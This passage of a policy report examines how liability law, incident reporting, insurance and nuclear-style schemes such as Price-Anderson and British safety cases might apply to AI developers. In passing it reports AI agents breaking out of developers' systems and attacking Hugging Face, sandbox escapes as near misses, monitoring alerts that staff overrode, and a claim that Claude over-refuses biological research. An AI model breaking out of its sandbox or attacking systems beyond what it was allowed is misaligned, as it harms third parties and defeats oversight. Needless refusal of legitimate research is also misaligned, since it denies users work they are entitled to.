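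They also accept that compulsory disclosure would do no harm if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they doubt regulators know enough. American rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. A law requiring developers to publish their results would work best if it also said which tests to run, but it would probably be out of date on the newest dangers.

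### Keeping quiet about accidents

There is good evidence from medical devices that a company may avoid a lawsuit by saying nothing about an accident. Manufacturers must report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally publishes the reports. Between 1999 and 2019, however, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device send many reports, 5.8 million in total, to a separate database that the public could not see. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) compared the two sets of reports and found that only the public ones made lawsuits more likely.

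Manufacturers do not seem to have used the hidden database to conceal their worst accidents. They filed fewer reports there when they had more deaths and serious injuries, partly because the FDA's rules excluded reports of deaths. But the result means that a company that publishes its accidents can expect more lawsuits than one that does not.

AI companies have so far been more open than this would suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their models, although OpenAI did so only after Hugging Face had announced the July attack. But LASST and California have both based parts of their lawsuits on what OpenAI and the outside investigators revealed, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed. If any of those companies has since kept an accident quiet, outsiders might not know.

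Similarly, victims may avoid suing so that others will keep sharing information about attacks. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* suggests that this is why technically sophisticated companies such as Hugging Face don't sue over security breaches. The commenter is guessing at Hugging Face's motives, but the guess fits the company's public statements.

Aviation has a well-tested way of protecting people who report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

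The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting system the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports. NASA's staff remove the names, then add the reports to a public database and warn the industry of any urgent danger. The system has received more than two million reports.

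Reporters get limited protection in return. If the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way, it will still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence as long as

- the pilot sent the report within ten days,
- the violation was inadvertent,
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the past five years.

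A similar system could collect near misses from AI companies, such as an agent that escapes its sandbox but harms nobody. It would need some changes, partly because there are so few leading developers that removing a company's name might not conceal its identity. The aviation scheme also protects individuals from the regulator but doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits. It excludes accidents, so an equivalent would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Although aviation experts value the reports highly, nobody can say how many crashes they have prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

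Protecting reports from use in court could also deprive victims of evidence. Congress dealt with this problem for hospitals in 2005. A hospital's confidential report to a patient safety organisation is generally privileged, so a patient cannot use it in a lawsuit, but the patient's medical records are not privileged. An equivalent law for AI would protect the engineers' analysis of what went wrong and leave the agent's logs available to the victim.

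### Lawyers in charge of safety research

A company that expects a lawsuit may put its lawyers in charge of finding out what happened, because communications with lawyers are often privileged. After a data breach in 2019 affected some 100 million customers of the bank Capital One, for example, the bank's lawyers oversaw an investigation by the security company Mandiant. But a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of litigation.

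Rulings like this have made lawyers more cautious. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) drew on more than 60 interviews with people who respond to breaches, and found that lawyers often tell investigators to share their findings with only a few of the client's staff, not to recommend improvements, or not to write a report at all. The client is then less likely to learn how to prevent the next attack.

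Meta faces a similar allegation, though it concerns virtual reality and not AI models. Two former researchers told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research into harm to children. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. No comparable testimony has emerged about research on AI agents, but the agents' break-ins are cybersecurity incidents, so they are likely to involve the same lawyers and habits.

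But records can also help a defendant. A developer accused of carelessness can use them to show which tests it ran, what the results were and how it responded. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk could reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. They also point to aviation software, whose developers must document their work in detail and let regulators audit it.

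This evidence mostly shows what professionals believe, not how cases turn out, and it applies best to companies that act on what they find. A developer's records will help it if they show that a team found a flaw and fixed it, and will rightly hurt it if they show that the company knew of the flaw and released the model anyway. The difficult cases are those where a warning was vague or the only remedy was to delay the product. Courts could help by giving developers credit for investigating and by not treating every unheeded warning as negligence.

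### Do lawsuits stop useful products?

The most familiar complaint about liability is that it discourages innovation, including innovation that would make people safer. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) argues that liability is hardest on new products with uncertain risks. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory Regime* (2025) predicts that a Senate bill letting people sue over defective AI systems would make developers spend their time "bubble-wrapping their tools". A LessWrong commenter imagines a man who breaks his leg when his home-made deck collapses, blames bad advice from the free version of ChatGPT and wins over a sympathetic jury.

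Studies of other industries have found mixed effects. Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Average liability costs raised a firm's research spending relative to sales by 15%, presumably because firms were looking for safer designs. Low and moderate liability costs also had a positive effect on new products, but very high costs had a negative one. The study compared different firms instead of following the same firms through a change in the law, so part of the relationship may exist because innovative firms attract more claims.

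A later study, reported in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016), found that patents for medical devices fell by 14% in states that made it harder to sue doctors for malpractice. If liability discouraged innovation, companies should have invented more devices for those doctors to use. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may have less interest in buying equipment that prevents injuries.

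Actual lawsuits do slow the introduction of new products. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. Mass lawsuits over a type of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the company being sued was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. Competitors selling the same type of device also introduced fewer new ones, but the drop was about half as large. The slowdown did not spread to other types of device, and applications recovered around two years after the litigation ended.

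Companies seem to delay partly because they fear a plaintiff will use a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective. The general rule against such evidence varies by state, and a plaintiff's lawyers may find ways around it. The delay reduces safety if the new design is better. However, devices introduced during and after the litigation had a smaller share of deaths and injuries among their reported problems. Galasso and Luo caution that they did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could measure how severe the reported problems were but not how likely they were.

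AI developers replace their models every few months, so they could not wait seven years. They would probably release the new model and take the legal risk, or restrict the feature that led to the lawsuit.

The clearest evidence that liability can do harm concerns suppliers. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont sold polymer to Vitek, a small maker of jaw implants. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and many patients sued DuPont because it could pay. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Large suppliers decided that the small implant market was not worth the risk and began to withdraw, which left makers of heart valves and pacemakers short of materials too.

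*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others after 1990. The paper estimates that the loss of new devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, a figure that does not count any injuries avoided. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers who took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually after four or five years.

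Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI, and the resemblance is close. Developers such as Anthropic sell general-purpose models to thousands of small companies, some of which could not pay for a serious accident. If victims could always collect from the developer, it might refuse to supply companies that build agents for hospitals, as DuPont's fellow suppliers stopped supplying implant makers. But a developer has much more influence over what an agent does than DuPont had over the shape of a jaw implant, so a complete exemption from liability would be harder to justify. Holding the developer liable only for its own carelessness would be a reasonable compromise.

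### The vaccine scheme

Congress responded to a similar withdrawal in the vaccine market with a different remedy. In the early 1980s, many parents came to believe that the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had damaged their children's brains. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine lawsuits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

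Some of the plaintiffs probably blamed the wrong cause. Berkovic and colleagues (2006) tested 14 people whose brain damage had been attributed to whooping cough vaccine and found that 11 had genetic mutations associated with severe epilepsy.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a compensation fund, now financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. An injured person must claim from the fund before suing a manufacturer. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination, the claimant does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The fund covers care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and has paid out more than $5 billion. Manufacturers and health workers must also report certain reactions, so the scheme does not rely on lawsuits to reveal problems.

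The scheme kept manufacturers in the market and may have encouraged new vaccines. Galasso and Luo describe a study by Amy Finkelstein (2004) of three policies that promoted the use of existing vaccines, including the 1986 scheme. Clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold, but that figure covers all three policies, and the other two worked by increasing demand.

Manufacturers may now have less reason to improve their vaccines. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that the Act bars lawsuits claiming a company should have designed a safer vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody was left to make sure manufacturers kept up with scientific advances.

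A fund for victims of AI agents would be harder to run than the one for vaccine injuries. The FDA approves each vaccine before it goes on sale, and doctors can list the known reactions. No regulator approves agents this way, and a list of the harms they might cause would soon be incomplete. The case for limiting lawsuits is also weaker for most agents than for vaccines, which the government wants almost every child to receive.

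### Changes already made to chatbots

The lawsuits over chatbots are the best evidence so far of how AI companies respond to liability. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

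Character.AI withdrew a product that some teenagers presumably enjoyed without coming to harm, as critics of liability predict. Within a few weeks of that withdrawal, OpenAI added a safeguard and kept its product available, as supporters of liability predict. Whether Character.AI went too far depends on how dangerous the conversations were, which the companies' settlement with Garcia did not resolve.

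Developers also make their models refuse some useful requests. According to the LessWrong post, Claude blocks biological research in general, when it need only block answers that would make a human adviser guilty of a crime. Such refusals may be excessive, but they are weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits because developers have other reasons for them, including the fear of helping someone make a biological weapon.

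### Moving beyond the courts' reach

Strict liability for careful American developers could shift business to developers that victims cannot easily sue. A US court can order a foreign company to pay damages, but the money is hard to collect if the company has no assets in the United States. Implants are a partial precedent. After 1990, patenting by American implant makers fell even when compared with patenting by foreign makers, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States.

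The LessWrong proposal would make whoever runs a model liable, so a developer could shift liability to others by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and letting them run it. A commenter objected that this gives developers "an enormous incentive for open weights", especially for their riskiest models. The poster replied that most businesses would rather pay Anthropic to run Claude and take on the risk than bear it themselves by running Kimi, a downloadable Chinese model. The commenter answered that Anthropic would be crazy to accept unlimited risk.

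Both have a point, and the outcome would depend on what Anthropic charged for bearing the risk. But the problem comes largely from holding only the person who runs the model liable. Negligence law covers careless publication, so a developer can still be liable after giving the model away. An American business that runs a foreign model also remains liable for its own carelessness, which gives it a reason to ask how safe the model is. It may still set up a judgment-proof subsidiary to run its riskiest agents, and commenters in the same discussion expected even individuals to do this.

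So far, it is only a prediction that liability would lead AI developers to publish their model weights or move abroad. Developers have published weights for years for commercial and scientific reasons, and no leading American developer has moved abroad to avoid lawsuits.

### Procedures kept for show

Liability can also encourage precautions that protect the company more than the public. The best evidence comes from medicine. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease. In states that directly limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. Some of the treatment given before the limits had apparently reduced the risk of a lawsuit but done little for patients.

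Negligence is more likely than strict liability to have this effect, because a developer can win a negligence case by having followed the right procedure. The LessWrong post makes this a main argument for no-fault liability, which would give companies no credit for "bureaucratic processes that render them blameless". Another commenter feared that stricter liability would make developers so cautious that people lost much of the benefit of AI. Strict liability should produce less paperwork for its own sake, but it may well lead to more refusals.

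Regulation can have the same fault. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which described habitual "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Companies and regulators completed the formal procedures while serious safety problems remained. British engineers have had similar trouble with safety cases that were mainly paperwork.

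Courts and regulators still have reason to use procedures despite these failures. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell reasons that regulators know too little about each company's risks, while liability is too weak when victims do not sue or the company cannot pay. He concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator could require the obvious tests, and the threat of damages would give developers a reason to go further.

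A court can also look at whether a precaution worked. If it gave OpenAI credit simply for having a monitoring tool, even though staff let the test continue after the June alert, it would encourage other companies to buy monitors and ignore their alerts. Nobody has shown that OpenAI kept its tool just for appearances.

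## Who pays for a nuclear accident: the Price-Anderson Act and the conventions

Nuclear law already combines regulation with liability that mostly does not depend on carelessness. In most countries with nuclear power, the operator must compensate the public for an accident even if it took every reasonable precaution. It must also carry insurance or other financial security, so that victims are not left suing a bankrupt company. In return, most countries limit how much the operator must pay.

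The operator pays for a nuclear accident even if it happened because a supplier delivered a faulty valve or an engineer misread a gauge. Others who helped cause the accident rarely pay. Lawyers call this rule channelling. An engineer may still be prosecuted, but has little reason to fear a lawsuit from the plant's neighbours.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In the 1950s American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because they could not buy enough insurance. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident might cause $7 billion of property damage, while insurers together offered $60 million of cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that Congress wanted to ensure there was money for victims and to remove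 a barrier to private investment. The original Act added $500 million of government money to the insurers' $60 million and freed the industry from liability above that total.

Congress later replaced the government's share for large reactors with money from the industry. Plant owners must now carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site, the most that insurers will sell. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site.

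If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the rest equally per reactor. Congress created this pool in 1975. An owner may have to pay up to about $158 million for each of its reactors after an accident at somebody else's plant, however well it runs its own. The pool has 95 reactors, including a shut-down one in California, so it could raise about $15 billion. If that might not be enough, the owners must pay a surcharge of up to 5%. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the limit on the industry's total liability, including the first $500 million, at about $16.3 billion.

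Congress decides whether anyone pays for damage above the cap. The Act commits Congress to consider further relief but does not specify where the money would come from. The US Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because of that commitment.

The table follows two imaginary accidents through the layers.

| Source of money | Most it can pay | $6 billion accident | $40 billion accident |
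|---|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The pool of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $5.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| The 5% surcharge | $0.8 billion | $0 | $0.8 billion |
| Congress, if it agrees, or the victims | No limit | $0 | $23.7 billion |

After the $6 billion accident, owners would owe about $58 million per reactor. They need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so they would finish paying in the third year. After the $40 billion accident, they would still be paying in the seventh. The annual limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but victims might have to wait. In both cases, a federal court would also have to approve a plan for whom to pay first, because the claims would exceed 15% of the fund.

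In 2021 the NRC recommended extending the Act by only ten years, according to *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, an article from the NEI, the industry's trade association. In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The deadline affects only new reactors, since existing ones keep their protection for as long as they run.

### Where negligence still matters: Three Mile Island

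American nuclear law imposes strict liability only in some cases. A victim's claim follows the tort law of the state where the accident happened, unless that law conflicts with the Act. The operator gives up most of its defences only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a large release of radiation that the NRC expects to cause substantial damage outside the plant. The operator then cannot argue that it took reasonable care, or that the victim or someone else was at fault. A victim may also sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance and the pool cover whoever is liable.

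The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed how much this distinction matters. In March 1979 a reactor there partly melted, and the state's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. Insurers gave families money for living expenses almost at once and asked them to return what they did not spend. The insurers also paid the lost wages of more than 600 people and families, and settled a class action over residents' economic losses. Under ordinary negligence law, many of these people might have received nothing because their losses were purely financial, like those of the businesses near the Los Angeles gas leak.

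People who believed that radiation had made them ill did much worse. The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the plant's owner kept its legal defences. About 2,000 people sued. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that the owner had breached its duty of care only if the plant released more radiation than federal rules allowed. The test cases then failed because the plaintiffs could not show that they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses. Strict liability would not have helped them, because they would still have had to prove causation.

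The insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The pool paid nothing and has not been used for any American accident since. The owner's losses were far larger. Cleaning up the reactor took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion, and the reactor, which had been running commercially for only three months, never ran again. The NRC now requires each site to carry $1.06 billion of separate insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor.

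### The Paris and Vienna conventions

Many other countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, or the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to all countries. Both go further than American law by making the operator liable without proof of fault after any nuclear accident, with narrow exceptions such as war, and by barring victims from suing anyone else. The operator can recover the money from an engineer only if the engineer meant to cause the damage, and from a supplier only if their contract allows it.

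*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) puts the total available under the Paris system at €1.5 billion. The operator must cover at least €700 million. Under a supplementary convention, public funds add €500 million and the member states together add €300 million. The revised Vienna Convention requires at least 300 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or roughly $400 million. These amounts are minimums, and some countries, such as Germany and Switzerland, put no limit on the operator's liability.

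A convention helps foreign victims only if the country with the reactor has joined it. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to farmers in other countries who had to destroy contaminated food. The United States has joined a newer agreement, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which would provide up to about $57 million more after an American accident. Suppliers still bear some of the cost under this agreement, because Congress decided that they should fund America's contributions after accidents abroad instead of the operators.

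In 2010, with the Bhopal gas disaster in mind, India's parliament let nuclear operators recover money from companies that had sold them defective equipment. American and French reactor makers held back from building in India, much as suppliers withdrew from the market for medical implants. Parliament dropped the provision in December 2025.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japanese law held nuclear operators strictly liable, channelled all liability to them and set no cap on it. Three reactors melted down and well over 100,000 people left their homes. The law excused operators from liability for damage caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government did not apply this exception to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant.

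The law had required TEPCO to have only 120 billion yen of financial security for the plant, then about $1.5 billion. That money came from the government, because private insurers did not cover earthquakes. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have since passed $90 billion, about 60 times the required security. TEPCO could not have paid that much and survived. The government therefore set up a body that lends TEPCO the money for compensation, which TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies repay over decades. In 2012 the government also took control of TEPCO in return for 1 trillion yen. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment. Taxpayers pay the cost of financing the scheme, and electricity customers pay much of the rest.

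Thousands of people also sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because of channelling, without needing to decide whether the design was at fault.

Victims thus received more under an uncapped rule than a capped one would have guaranteed, but only because the government provided the money. The Congressional Research Service calculated that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about damages above that limit.

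### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy because it saves operators the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) put the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their method and arrived at about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. For 95 reactors, these estimates range from $57 million to $2.1 billion a year. They differ so much because they depend on how likely the worst accidents are, and none has happened in the United States.

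Defenders reply that the subsidy has cost little in practice. NEI quotes the NRC's conclusion that the Act had operated for more than 60 years "with minimal cost to the taxpayer". That is true, but the cost of a guarantee depends on the risk as well as on the claims so far. Someone who insures a friend's house for free takes on a risk even if the friend never makes a claim.

A liability cap set above what a company owns hardly changes how careful it is, because the company couldn't pay more than it owns anyway. Price-Anderson's $16.3 billion total is more than many owners could pay, but no single owner pays all of it. In the $6 billion accident, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay $58 million towards the pool, the same amount per reactor as every other owner. Liability alone would give it far too little reason to prevent the accident.

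A plant's owner has other reasons to prevent an accident, though. An owner whose reactor melts down loses an asset worth billions of dollars, as the owner of Three Mile Island did, and the NRC can shut the owner's other plants.

### Insurers and owners as inspectors

Insurers also have a reason to prevent accidents, since they pay the first $500 million. Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, summarises how they try to do this in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), relying largely on a 2022 study by J. E. Gudgel. American Nuclear Insurers, the only group that sells the compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and charges riskier ones higher premiums. Its plant ratings agree reasonably well with the NRC's.

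Insurers may have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation, while the government's main estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual incidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, and premiums include a margin for uncertainty, both of which weaken the evidence. At a rate of one in 400, America's reactors would also have suffered core damage about every four years. They have suffered none since 1979, so either the insurers were too pessimistic or the plants became much safer.

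The owners also police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded it in 1979, after Three Mile Island, when they realised that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO's teams inspect every plant and pass on good practices. Owners have to belong to INPO to join Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is owned by its policyholders and covers damage to the plants themselves.

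INPO normally keeps its findings private, but it has used them to force out executives. In the 1980s it repeatedly warned the Philadelphia Electric Company about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, where the NRC then found operators asleep in the control room. INPO eventually took its complaints to the board and the NRC, and the company's two top executives left.

It is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement is due to insurers or INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Insurers also have a limited stake. American Nuclear Insurers cannot lose more than $500 million on a policy, so it has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

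### Proposals to copy the scheme for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) is the fullest early proposal to copy Price-Anderson for AI. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or the kind of thing harmed, such as a power grid. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance.

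The proposal addresses the problem of judgment-proof developers, because an insurer would charge for the danger every year, before any accident. Trout adds that the companies that race furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk, and that a premium set by an outside insurer would offset this error. He thinks a cap on liability would do little harm if it were high enough, and suggests that raising it beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less business but not take more care.

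His later article explains why insurance might work badly alongside negligence. Since courts often judge care by industry practice, a single insurer covering every developer could keep its payments down by making sure they all met the usual standard, without raising it. If the insurer paid for research that led to a better safeguard, courts might start to expect that safeguard from all its customers. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for an accident whether or not the developer met the standard, so a better safeguard saves it money. This is a good argument against relying on negligence for catastrophes, but it is weaker for ordinary accidents, where several insurers would compete and courts can find a whole industry careless, as Hand did with the tugs.

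For AI, Trout would require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would be no stricter than the parent wanted. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell this much cover, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer like the one nuclear plant owners have. It would also threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint scheme if the developers did not form one.

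### AI insurance in 2026

Insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American insurers applied this year to exclude AI from their policies. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April. In July, the company that drafts many standard American policies confirmed that it was working on exclusions specifically for AI agents.

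Leading developers can buy only modest cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million, less than the cover for a single nuclear site. Specialist insurers such as AIUC sell policies to businesses that use agents, but only up to $50 million. Insurers told Trout that they might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. At that rate, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with about $1.5 million for a nuclear site.

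Many older business insurance policies still cover harm from AI agents only because nobody thought to exclude it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that insurers have not priced most of this risk. Its 37 authors, who include insurers and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on safety standards. For the worst disasters, they suggest a mutual insurer for leading developers, with government support. According to CSIS, they outline a first layer of about $500 million in private insurance, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions, which closely resembles Price-Anderson.

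CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme, in which federal money would pay for damage that exceeds the industry's share. That would be more generous than today's Price-Anderson Act, under which Congress has promised only to consider helping victims of accidents at large reactors.

Not everyone thinks this is necessary. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, since existing policies pay some claims and a specialised market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. But the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that its insurers competed on price and did little to make their customers more secure. A single mutual insurer would not face that competition, but it would still need to know what to inspect.

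### How well would it fit?

Price-Anderson depends on knowing where the reactors are. There are fewer than a hundred, on known sites under one regulator, and an accident at one does not damage the others. Thousands of companies, however, run AI agents built on the same few models. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers account for more than 80% of businesses' use of such models, so a single flaw could cause losses at many companies at once.

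The small number of developers is also a problem for a shared pool. If an accident used up the whole nuclear pool, the owners of 95 reactors would owe at most $166 million per reactor. If five AI developers had to fill a $20 billion pool, each would owe $4 billion, perhaps just after the government had told all of them to switch off similar models. That would give them a strong reason to inspect one another, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. American nuclear owners lost little by sharing what they knew, because they mostly sold electricity in separate regions.

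A nuclear owner also loses its reactor in a meltdown, whereas OpenAI still had its models after the attack on Hugging Face. An AI developer therefore lacks one of the strongest incentives a nuclear owner has to prevent accidents. A scheme that spread the developer's liability across the industry would need to replace that incentive, for example by charging the developer responsible much more than the others.

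Trout would also reverse the channelling in nuclear law, which makes the company that runs the plant liable and protects the company that designed the reactor. Under Trout's approach, the company that made the model would be liable and the deployer would be protected. That is reasonable where the developer runs the model on its own computers and can monitor or stop it. It makes less sense once somebody has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. A deployer that gives an agent control of a power station without any backup should also bear some liability, although the developer's insurer could refuse to allow that use.

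Someone would have to decide which events count. Although radiation can be measured at a plant's fence, the NRC's decision about Three Mile Island still affected thousands of claims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to classify, because the damage was modest and lawyers could argue for years about whether it "easily could have" been a catastrophe.

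Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI, but accept that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. Even for reactors, whose physics engineers understood well, the insurers' and the government's estimates in the 1970s and 1980s differed by a factor of 50. Trout replies that insurers have usually coped with dangers they knew about but could not measure, and have failed with dangers nobody had imagined, such as the attacks of September 11. By that test, agents breaking out of a developer's computers have become easier to insure since July. Before a nuclear plant can start running, its operator also has to persuade a regulator that it is safe, which helps the plant's insurer in a way that an AI insurer would lack.

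## What a nuclear operator must show before it runs: the British safety case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites. An operator must persuade ONR in advance with a safety case. *Safety cases*, the guide ONR's inspectors use, says that before a hazard poses any real risk, the operator should explain how it will control it.

A nuclear operator has to show why its plant is safe before it can run the plant. This duty separates nuclear work from AI development more sharply than any other. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to test its hacking agents, or to restart the tests in July. If Hugging Face had sued, it would have had to show what OpenAI should have done differently.

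### Sizewell B, from licence to start-up

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, is the most recent nuclear power station Britain has finished. The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board, which planned it, gave the regulator a safety report before receiving permission to build. A public inquiry then examined the plans for 340 days between 1983 and 1985. The board received its site licence in 1987, and the reactor first started up in January 1995.

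Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may build or run a reactor without a licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites* explains that the regulator must first be satisfied with the safety case and the site. The licence alone does not allow a company to switch the reactor on. It comes with 36 standard conditions that cover the rest of the plant's life, and several of them require the operator to justify what it wants to do next.

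| Licence condition | What the operator must justify |
|---|---|
| 19 | Building the plant |
| 20 | Changing the design during construction |
| 21 | Commissioning, which means testing the finished plant |
| 23 | Any operation that may affect safety |
| 22 | Changing the working plant or experimenting on it |
| 15 | Continuing to rely on the safety case, at regular reviews |
| 35 | Dismantling the plant |

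ONR can require the operator to get its consent before important steps, such as loading the first fuel. It can also order a working plant to shut down. Breaking a licence condition is a crime.

The operator owns the safety case, even if contractors write much of it. ONR expects the operator's staff to understand the argument and its assumptions, and it expects the people who will use the safety case to help prepare it. For a new design, the safety case is mostly a statement of what the company intends to achieve. By the time the plant runs, the company must have evidence that it has done so.

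A full safety case covers how the plant works, what could go wrong, how likely each fault is and what its consequences would be. Faults include burst pipes, floods and staff mistakes. For each serious fault, the operator identifies the equipment or procedure that would deal with it and gives reasons to believe it would work. The operator must also admit where its knowledge is weak.

The operator derives operating rules from this analysis, such as the maximum pressure allowed, and condition 23 requires it to obey them at all times. The rules specify in advance when staff must stop, whereas OpenAI's staff had to decide this for themselves after the June alert.

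Engineers who did not write the safety case check it before it leaves the company. The most important proposals also go to a nuclear safety committee. Condition 13 requires every operator to have such a committee, which must include someone independent of the company's operations. The company may reject the committee's advice, but it must tell ONR and give its reasons. ONR's inspectors then examine a sample of the work, concentrating on the greatest hazards and anything new or uncertain.

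### A claim, an argument and some evidence

A safety case consists of many small chains of reasoning. One of the hardest at Sizewell B concerned the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency, because it was the first such system in Britain to depend on software. The reactor also has a second shutdown system, which uses simple magnetic components instead of a computer.

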